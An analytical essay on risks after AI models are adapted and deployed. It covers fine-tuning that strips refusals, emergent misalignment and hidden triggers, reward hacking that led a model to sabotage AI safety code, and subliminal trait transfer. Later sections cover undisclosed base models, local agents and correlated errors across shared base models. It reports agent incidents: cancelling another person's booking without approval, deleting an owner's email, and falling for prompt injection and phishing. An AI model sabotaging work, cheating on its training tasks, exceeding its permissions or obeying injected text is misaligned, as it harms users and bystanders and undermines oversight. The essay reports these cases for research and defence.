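Frontier developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a company that adapts one may assume that the refusals will survive. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, gave them 330 harmful requests, and showed that the refusals often don't survive.

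Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its rate of harmful answers from under 2% to almost 90%. The results for harmless data are more relevant to ordinary companies. Fine-tuning on either of two widely used sets of everyday instructions raised the rate from about 5% to more than 30% for GPT-3.5, and from below 1% to between 16% and 19% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Mixing examples of safe refusals into the data helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour.

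*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), a later paper with the same lead author, offers a likely explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request, so that it begins with something like a refusal. Fine-tuning greatly changes the probabilities of those tokens, and once the answer starts differently, little else stops the model from continuing. The models tested are now old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. But any company can run the same comparison before and after its own training.

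A model that loses its refusals becomes more obedient to bad users. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

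On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some of these answers endorsed AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. The flaws alone therefore weren't the cause. Training seems to have favoured a general pattern of secretly harming the user, which then appeared in other subjects. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

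*Nature* published an extended version in January 2026, in which some models gave misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. Replications have confirmed the effect but found very different rates. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from open-weight models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sport. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

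In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine newer open-weight models. The share of misaligned answers rose tenfold, from 0.07% to 0.68%, which is still only about a thirtieth of the rate for GPT-4o. The effect depends on the base model and the data, so a company can't apply a figure from one product to another.

A company that wants a good medical model is more likely to reward cheating by accident during reinforcement learning than to train the model on bad advice deliberately. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of rewarding cheating at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers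 asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Later safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. It was simpler and more effective to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but it mostly did not become misaligned elsewhere. Composer 2.5 also cheated in training, by recovering deleted code from a cache file. This is a good reason to test Composer for wider bad habits outside programming, though one such incident doesn't mean that it acquired any.

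The damage may be easy to repair once someone finds it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. Overall, the evidence supports testing after every round of post-training more than avoiding post-training. The base model's safety results can't replace these tests, because they were measured before the company changed the weights.

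### Traits that pass through distillation

Companies often use one model to write training data for another, and usually filter the data first. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering may not stop the first model's traits from passing to the second. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that did not fit the required format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

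A misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment in the same way. In one experiment the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and in another they kept only correct solutions to maths problems. The students still sometimes gave misaligned answers, including some that supported eliminating humanity.

The hidden transfer generally worked only if teacher and student had started from the same base model, or from two nearly identical ones. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let the student have the original parameters and let the teacher's differ from them by a small change, *d*. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

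*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's change is

*s* · *d* = *η* |*Jd*|²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly towards the teacher, or not at all, whatever the training data is about. If the change that made the teacher like owls also slightly affected its choice of numbers, copying the numbers can bring back some of the liking for owls. The calculation doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. If the student started from different parameters, *d* would no longer be a small change from its own starting point, and the argument would fail.

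This condition limits the danger from distillation between rival companies. If Moonshot trained a Kimi model on Claude's answers, Kimi could learn anything visible in them, such as a style or a false belief, but hidden traits should mostly not transfer. The risk is greater when a company builds successive versions of its own product on the same base model. Suppose version 1 has picked up a bad habit, and the company uses it to write training examples for version 2, which starts again from the original base. Version 2 could acquire the habit even if careful readers found no sign of it in the examples.

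Fireworks' method for training its legal model carries less of this risk. It trained Kimi K2.6 on selected answers from the unmodified Kimi K2.6, so the teacher had no added traits to pass on. An auditor can't tell these cases apart without knowing which base model the student started from and which models produced its data.

### When the base model is a secret

Developers often don't disclose which base model a specialised model was built on. Intercom would not tell VentureBeat which open-weight model it had used for Fin Apex, partly for competitive reasons. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* does not name the base model either, although Fin Apex was already answering nearly all of Fin's English-language chats and emails.

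Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, told VentureBeat that pre-training had become "kind of a commodity". VentureBeat asked what Intercom gains by keeping its base model secret if the base matters so little. McCabe may be right that the choice of base has little effect on performance, but it could still affect safety. Models built on two different bases might resolve the same share of customer issues but differ in how easily a user can manipulate them, or in how well the bases' safeguards survive post-training.

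Cursor faced the same issue in March 2026, when it introduced Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company until it confirmed using Kimi K2.5. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission a mistake, and the company named the base model in its technical report.

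Part of the dispute was about Kimi's licence, which, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model prominently in their products. Moonshot first raised concerns, then confirmed that Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership with Fireworks. This resolved the licensing question, but customers had still chosen the product without knowing it was built on Kimi.

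Cursor replied that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had come from the base. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Cursor merely renamed Kimi, but it is nearly useless as a measure of what Composer inherited. Betley and colleagues changed a model's behaviour across many subjects with 6,000 examples, a tiny fraction of its total training, and a habit from pre-training could equally survive a lot of later training. The only way to find out what Composer inherited is to test both models.

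Because of Cursor's disclosure, people with access to Composer can run the same harmful requests through it and Kimi K2.5 to see whether Cursor's training strengthened or weakened the refusals. They cannot inspect the training data, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists as undisclosed for Composer 2.5.

A Fin customer has fewer ways to check the model's safety. VentureBeat notes that Apex is available only inside Fin, so a customer can test the whole product but not the model without Intercom's filters and instructions. The customer also can't look up safety tests of the base model or check whether a newly discovered weakness in an open-weight model affects Apex. If Intercom changes the base model, the customer's earlier tests may no longer apply, and Intercom could make that change without renaming the product.

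Many buyers also care where a model comes from. VentureBeat observes that the most capable base models with permissive licences come disproportionately from Chinese laboratories. A model's country of origin does not make it unsafe, but a bank or government department may have rules about origin, and it can apply them only if it knows which base model a specialised model was built on.

A contract could require the seller to name the base model in confidence, to say which other models produced the training data, and to give notice before changing either. Without such terms, outsiders must rely on clues. Users identified the base model of Composer 2 because Cursor had left visible references to Kimi, but a more careful company could remove such references.

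## Who runs personal models and whom they serve

People may call an AI model personal because it runs on their own device, because it is adapted to them, or because it acts in their interest. A product can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) points out that ChatGPT can refer to all of a user's past conversations and that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's search history. Both assistants may be closely adapted to their user, but they run on a company's computers.

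Only the owner can switch off a general model that runs on their laptop, but the model has no information about them until they give it notes or files. A phone's built-in model also runs on the owner's device, but the phone maker keeps much more control over it. Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* describes small on-device models as a big part of Apple's AI strategy for the iPhone. Apple chooses these models and can replace them in a software update.

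| Example | Does the model run on the owner's device? | Is it adapted to the owner? | Who can change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with memory | No | Yes, through past conversations | OpenAI |
| Muse Glimmer on a laptop | Yes | Only if the owner adapts it | The owner |
| Apple's built-in iPhone model | Yes | Only through data on the phone | Apple |
| OpenClaw, a local agent, using Claude | No, only the agent software does | Yes, through notes and files | Anthropic |

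The table leaves out whether each product acts in its owner's interest, because the design alone doesn't determine that. It depends on what the product does when the owner wants one thing and the company behind it would profit from another.

### What fits on a personal device

The main limit on local models is usually memory. The weights take up roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

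At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes (GB) and one with 816 billion needs about 408 GB. At the usual 16 bits, both need four times as much. Reducing the number of bits is called quantisation, and it makes a model somewhat less accurate. According to IT-Online, Meta says its 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, needs over 55 GB at full precision and under 20 GB at about 4 bits.

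The software developer Simon Willison ran an 18.16 GB version on a laptop. He likes models of this size because a machine with 32 GB of memory still has plenty of room for other programs (Willison, 2026). His file averages about 4.8 bits per parameter instead of 4. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so these formats also store scaling factors for groups of weights and usually keep some weights at higher precision.

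The model also needs working memory, called the KV cache, for the text it is processing. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives the cache size as 52 kibibytes per token for Muse Glimmer and 840 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model of almost the same size. At those rates, 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would need about 5 GB for Muse Glimmer and 86 GB for Gemma. Models that keep only recent tokens in most of their layers, as Muse Glimmer does, need less than this. Still, two models with files of the same size can differ a lot in how long a document they can handle on the same laptop.

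A mixture-of-experts model is fast for its size but saves no memory, because all its parameters must be available in case they are used for the next token. Tunguz (2026), in *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle*, describes replacing the 26-billion-parameter model behind his email and coding agent with Laguna S 2.1, which has 118 billion parameters but activates only 8 billion per token. Both ran at the same speed on his laptop. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* lists a more extreme case, with a trillion parameters and 32 billion active.

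| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 4 bits | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 15 GB | 15 GB |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 8 billion | 59 GB | 4 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 408 GB | 21 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | 16 GB |

Kimi K2.6 reads about as much data per token as Muse Glimmer but needs 33 times as much memory for its weights. Fetching the weights from storage when needed would be very slow. At 3 GB a second, the speed Goedecke assumes for a phone, Laguna could take over a second to produce each token.

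Fine-tuning a local model takes more memory than running it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives one 80 GB data-centre chip as the practical minimum for LoRA training. Most owners will therefore adapt a model by giving it notes and documents to read, much as providers of hosted assistants do.

### The cognitive core

A smaller model would avoid most of these problems if it could reason well. In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, proposed a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his definition of it as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would run all the time on every personal computer and look up whatever it didn't know.

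Karpathy explained his reasoning later that year in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Pre-training stores facts in a model and teaches it general ways to solve problems. He thinks frontier models are large mostly because they memorise so much of the internet, a lot of which is rubbish, and that this memory may even make them worse at problems unlike anything online. With much cleaner training data, about a billion parameters might be enough for a good core. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size would take up half a gigabyte and fit on almost any phone.

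Karpathy wanted to leave some knowledge in the cognitive core, because a model that has to look up everything can't reason very far. He also expected developers to distil the core from a much larger model. Somebody would therefore still have to train a frontier model, although the core's owner would not need to use one every day.

Small models have improved a great deal. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Goedecke compares it with a Gemma model 58 times smaller that scores about 65%. He attributes part of this improvement to distillation, in which a student model can train on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible token. It therefore learns more from each example than in ordinary training, which uses only the token that came next. But MMLU tests knowledge as well as reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show that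 a developer can separate the two.

Hugging Face lists more informative results for Muse Glimmer. The model scored 94.7 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition that needs few facts, and 22.0 without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It scored 74.6 on DeepSearch QA, where it could look for answers. This is roughly the pattern Karpathy would predict, but Muse Glimmer has 30 times as many parameters as he suggested. It also scored only 23.5 on a test of banking tasks that an agent has to carry out with tools, so a model that does well at competition mathematics can still be unreliable at office work.

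Goedecke suggests two reasons why a very small core might not work. First, people learn ways of reasoning from concrete examples, so a model stripped of those examples may lose that reasoning too. Second, small models may lack room for broad concepts. He cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, but activated "dog", "animal" and "pet" patterns in a larger one.

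His other doubt is about demand. People once thought GPT-3.5 on a phone would transform computing, but by the time small models passed that level, users wanted something better. In 2025 he called small models mostly toys. That now looks too harsh for models like Muse Glimmer, which Willison used to explore a large program. Tunguz also does real work with a local agent, but about 20% of Laguna's tool calls fail on his computer, down from 27% with the model it replaced. These figures come from one person's logs, not a controlled test, but they suggest that reliability will limit local agents for longer than knowledge will.

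### Local agents in 2026

The best-known local agent is OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. It usually sends its requests to a hosted model such as Claude or GPT, so a local agent doesn't necessarily use a local model. Owners can connect it to an open-weight model instead, and Hugging Face lists setups like this among the intended uses of Muse Glimmer.

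An agent needs broad permissions to be useful. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw agents had email accounts, unrestricted use of a command line and permission to edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The agents answered routine emails by themselves and asked their owners about suspicious ones. With these permissions, a single mistake can affect everything an agent does afterwards.

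In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent using Claude Opus 4.6 tried to get its owner into classes at an Australian gym. Willison quotes the agent's report that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth to third. According to ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the owner had not explicitly approved the cancellation and the agent could not undo it.

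ASD calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. The agent advanced its owner's interest in a narrow sense but harmed another customer. Making agents more loyal to their owners would not prevent this kind of harm, and could make it more common. The gym could have prevented it with an ordinary check on who was cancelling. Anthropic ran the model, so it had a chance to detect the behaviour. If the agent had used a local model, the gym's software would have been the only safeguard outside the owner's computer.

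Personal agents can also harm their owners. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a February news report about a director of AI alignment at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email. She said she "had to run" to her Mac mini. An owner can shut the agent down at the computer, but only if they notice the problem and are close enough to reach it.

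In these cases the agent went wrong without an attacker's involvement. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives its owner's request and the outside text as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell which instructions came from its owner. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a related case in June, in which an agent fell for the same sort of deceptive messages that fool people.

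In test results listed on Hugging Face, such attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% against the Chinese model Qwen3.6 27B. If an agent using Muse Glimmer read five malicious messages and each had an independent 28.4% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 81% of the time. Real attacks may be easier or harder to resist than those in the test, but no owner should give an agent with these odds access to both a bank account and an open inbox.

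Many owners also leave the agent itself poorly protected. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites findings that 63% of the OpenClaw installations connected to the internet required no authentication, and that 26% of 31,000 agent skills had exploitable flaws. Skills are add-on instructions for particular jobs, and many come from strangers. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, was easier to install but still left its sandbox, a protected area for running untrusted code, off by default.

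### Whose interests an assistant serves

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised everyone an AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". In his letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he contrasted this with unnamed rivals who he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He said people would use Meta's AI through devices such as glasses that see and hear what their wearers do, and that Meta would deliver it to billions of people through its products. He added that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced.

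In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg described agents that "work 24/7 on your behalf" (Oman Observer, *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*). He also warned against leaving control of advanced AI to a few companies or governments (Fortune, 2026). Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* replied that an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms does not give its user control over AI. This criticism is fair to the hosted agents but less so to Muse Glimmer, which Meta released at about the same time and which people can run without Meta.

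Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar made a more detailed version of the argument in 2025. They distinguish "platform agents", which a platform company controls and designs to serve its own interests, from "agent advocates", which act only for their users, as a lawyer represents one side of a deal. A shopping platform stands between buyers and sellers, takes a share of each sale and decides what both sides can see. An agent from the same company would play the same role with far more knowledge of buyers, who would have less reason to shop around on their own.

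They expected platform agents to become the default, because the large companies already have the users and need a return on their investment in AI. They also expected switching agents to get harder over time, since a new agent would lack the information the old one had gathered about its user over years. Their proposed remedies include publicly funded open models, affordable computing power and rules that stop platforms from blocking other companies' agents.

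The difference matters most when a company's interests conflict with the user's. Suppose somebody asks Meta's assistant whether to buy Meta's smart glasses or a rival's. An assistant that lived up to Zuckerberg's letter would recommend the rival's glasses if they suited the user better. But Meta earns more if the user buys Meta's glasses, and it controls the assistant's training, its hidden instructions and the web pages the assistant consults. Meta could bias the answer without any false statements, for instance by having the assistant dwell on the features where Meta's glasses are strongest, and the user has only Meta's word that it doesn't.

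An agent advocate from a company that sells no glasses would lack this conflict, but the company might take a commission from shops, or start to do so once it had enough users. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the developers of agent advocates would face the same temptations as the platforms, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an agent is loyal, even if its developer wants it to be.

The user could test for bias by giving the assistant the same two product descriptions many times and swapping the brand names in half the trials. If the assistant recommended one of the products in 70 of 100 trials under Meta's name, but in only 40 of 100 under the rival's, the name alone would have raised its recommendation rate by 30 percentage points. This would not prove that Meta intended the bias, which might come from reviews in the training data, but the user would know not to rely on the comparison.

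Anyone can run this test on a hosted assistant too, but the result holds only until the provider changes the assistant. A downloaded copy of Muse Glimmer stays the same. Meta may have trained a preference for its own products into the weights, but it can't add a sponsored instruction to that copy later, and anyone who finds a bias can publish a test for others to repeat on the identical file. Running a model locally therefore makes its loyalty easier to check but doesn't guarantee it.

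Kapoor and colleagues suggested running agent advocates either on local hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. In 2025 they thought that running them on a device was "likely to be technically infeasible for some time". Muse Glimmer has made that look too pessimistic for simple jobs, but for jobs that need a model the size of Kimi K2.6, an individual still has to rent a computer.

### What owners gain and what they give up

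A local model can work offline and without sending its owner's documents to anyone. Its owner also avoids the price rises, model retirements and rule changes that a hosted provider can impose. This continuity matters most to people who use a model as a companion, because they can keep the same file, and so the same personality, for as long as the hardware lasts.

Privacy depends on what the agent does as well as where the model runs. Hugging Face lists a test of whether models disclose remembered personal details in situations where they don't belong. Muse Glimmer did so 26.4% of the time and Qwen3.6 53.4%. A small model that looks up most facts reveals its owner's questions to a search engine. Lambert, in Interconnects, mentions an arrangement in which a local model reads private files and passes a summary to Claude. The files stay on the owner's machine, but the summary may contain what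 the owner wanted to keep private.

The main drawback of local models is that nobody oversees them. A hosted provider can look for signs of fraud or hacking across all its customers, close accounts, and correct a dangerous fault for everybody in one update. If someone finds a serious weakness in Muse Glimmer, Meta can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the old one, and each owner has to hear about the problem and install the replacement. Someone who runs OpenClaw with a local model has to keep the agent, its skills and the model up to date separately, and many owners won't do this well. A local companion that gives a vulnerable person dangerous advice will keep doing so unless that person or someone close to them intervenes.

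The owner of a local model gets the privacy and continuity, while the victims of a fraud, or a gym's other customers, bear part of the risk. An owner may therefore reasonably choose a local model even if it makes other people slightly less safe.

Owners can reduce the danger without giving up the model. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to approve and monitor the agents' actions. An owner could also give the agent a separate email account, a payment card with a low limit, and permission to draft messages but not to send or delete them. The agent would then save less time, but a malicious email could do much less damage.

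### The comparison with personal computers

Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, compares today's hosted AI with mainframes, the large shared computers that people once used through terminals. Cheaper chips put computers on people's desks, and he expects everyday AI to move onto personal devices too. Companies would still train the core models, and each owner's device would adapt them using data that never leaves the device. In this comparison, Zuckerberg's hosted agent belongs to the mainframe era. Daly, a software developer who criticised the 2026 essay, called the agent "a terminal to the king's computer".

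Kapoor and colleagues draw a less hopeful lesson from the same history. The hobbyists of the Homebrew Computer Club built alternatives to IBM's mainframes, and early internet users ran their own bulletin boards, but large companies regained control each time. Much of what people now do on a personal computer happens on somebody else's servers. Kapoor and colleagues hope that agents will be different because ordinary people could use them to get around a platform's restrictions, which previously took technical skill.

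Sharing machines also makes more economic sense for AI than it did for word processing. Someone who uses a local agent for an hour a day leaves the memory they bought for it idle about 96% of the time, while a data centre can serve other customers during the other 23 hours. Hosted models also keep improving, whereas the jobs that made personal computers useful, such as writing letters and making spreadsheets, hardly changed from year to year. If people keep wanting the best available agent, as Goedecke expects, a local one may always seem slightly inadequate, even when it can do everything a frontier model could do a year earlier.

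The comparison between personal models and personal computers is weakest when it comes to how each improves. People could write new software on their own computers, and some of those programs led to new industries. The owner of a personal model can adapt it but cannot train its successor, because that takes a data centre. If Meta stopped publishing weights, a copy of Muse Glimmer would keep working, but its owner would depend on another company to release a better model.

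## Risks from shared base models and from models working together

Cursor's coding model and Harvey's legal model come from different companies and do different work, but both began as versions of Moonshot's Kimi. A market can therefore offer many products but contain few independent models. A fault in a base model may appear in several companies' products, and customers often can't tell that these products share a base because many sellers don't disclose it. Other risks appear only when models work together, even if each model has passed its own tests.

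### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers depending on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same variety. They showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

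In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. If the second firm uses its own judgement, it may notice a good candidate whom the first firm underrated.

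Suppose the three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With errors that follow the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of a firm's hire would be:

| | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
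| Firm uses its own judgement | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 6.18 instead of 6.21, a loss of only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how large such losses can get in a similar hiring market, and concluded that monoculture did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The stronger reason to worry about it is that everyone may fail on the same cases.

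### How often services fail together

Suppose ten services each fail on 5% of cases. If their failures are independent, all ten fail on the same case with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about once in ten trillion cases. If they all use the same base model and make exactly the same errors as it does, all ten fail together on 5% of cases. Testing each service separately would not reveal this difference, because each fails on 5% of cases either way.

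Whether shared errors are worse than independent ones depends on how many of the systems need to work. Someone who applies to ten lenders may need only one to assess the application correctly, and is much better off if the lenders' errors are independent. But a company that needs ten services to work at once, each of which fails 5% of the time, would have a problem in 40% of cases if the failures were independent and in only 5% if they were identical.

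Real systems lie between these extremes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether models that share components also share failures. They divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. Two identical services that each fail on 5% of cases would score 20, because they fail together on 5% of cases, while independent services would fail together on only 0.25%.

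In one set of experiments, researchers trained small models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. Models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. On photographs, contrary to the researchers' expectations, models trained from scratch had more joint failures than models adapted from a shared base. On text, joint failures were most common when only a simple classifier was added to a completely unchanged base model. But a method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged produced about as many joint failures as full fine-tuning. The proportion of parameters two products share is therefore a poor guide to how many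 errors they share.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. One set had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

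Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by about 7 percentage points in the first set and 2 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A customer who buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Kim and colleagues then simulated job markets in which firms used language models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3% if the rankings had been independent and 75% if all firms had used the same ranking. Some of the rejected applicants may simply have been unsuitable.

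Monoculture also had some benefits in the simulation. When each firm had one vacancy to fill, applicants who were hired tended to get jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The strongest applicants got offers from many firms and could choose among them. Firms also hired better people with the newest models than with randomly selected ones, because the newest models were more accurate, even though they were also more alike.

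In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics supposed, which is notable because Raghavan helped start the debate in 2021.

### What a correlation does not show

Researchers often summarise shared errors as a correlation, which is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if they are identical. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured it on 50 forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The number of independent forecasters that *n* correlated ones are worth is roughly

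*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation. Ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten forecasters with the lower correlation about 2.2. At 0.40, even a thousand would be worth no more than 2.5. Fifty questions is a small test, but the formula shows why adding more models soon stops helping.

An average correlation between pairs of models does not show how often all of them fail together. Suppose the ten services consist of five pairs, and each pair shares a base model and all its errors. The average correlation is 0.11, and all ten fail together once in 3.2 million cases. Now suppose the services have ten unrelated bases, but about one case in 170 is so unusual that every service fails on it. The average correlation is still 0.11. To estimate the risk of a general failure, researchers have to look for those unusual cases.

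A high correlation doesn't prove a common origin either. Many questions have one tempting wrong answer that would also mislead people, so two unrelated models may both choose it more often than they would by chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measurement depends on what the researchers count as independent, and on which models and questions they include. Kim and colleagues' findings are good evidence that different models make similar mistakes, but weaker evidence about why.

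### The family tree of adapted models

Most evidence on shared base models comes from Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on the site and links adapted models to the models they were based on. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations of adaptation.

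Related models had similar licences, languages and intended tasks, but the study compared descriptions of the models, not their behaviour. An adapted model's documentation was on average about half as long as that of the model it was adapted from, so a warning about a base model may never reach someone who downloads a model two adaptations later.

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the origins of 109,211 models and found that 161 base models accounted for 90.1% of them.

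Many newer models are adapted from Chinese ones. According to *The ATOM Report* by Lambert and Brand (2026), the share of newly adapted language models with a Chinese base rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 69% that month, when Alibaba also released a new version. Lambert and Brand put its usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more. Chinese models are also widely used in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* found that among 2026 papers relying on a single open-weight model family, about half used Qwen and about 60% used a Chinese family, including Qwen.

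A broader count shows less concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads of all kinds of model, including those that make images or sort text. Among models less than a year old, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers for 15.8%. Models from volunteers and online groups made up most of the rest. But many of those groups repackage other developers' models, and the figures appear to credit whoever uploaded the copy, so they probably understate how much people depend on the original developers. Longpre and colleagues also found that concentration had fallen for several years and begun to rise again in 2025.

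The Qwen figures count uploads, many of which few people use, and the Qwen3 series alone has 66 models of different sizes, so the figures do not mean that most adapted models share one set of errors. Still, an attacker can download a popular base model, practise attacks on it in private for as long as necessary, and then try the successful ones on every product that may be based on it. A single weakness could affect many companies at once if post-training hasn't removed it.

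### When each model works and the group fails

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, although the systems increasingly interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two delivery agents with the same goal might block each other's route, which is miscoordination. Two agents bidding for the same scarce supplies might start a price war, which is conflict. Two shops' pricing agents might each learn that the other matches every price cut, and stop cutting prices. This is collusion, even if neither shop asked for it and the agents never exchanged messages.

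Small errors can also build up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then used factual questions to check how much of the information remained. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was only about 6% per rewrite, which a tester who checked just one might well consider acceptable.

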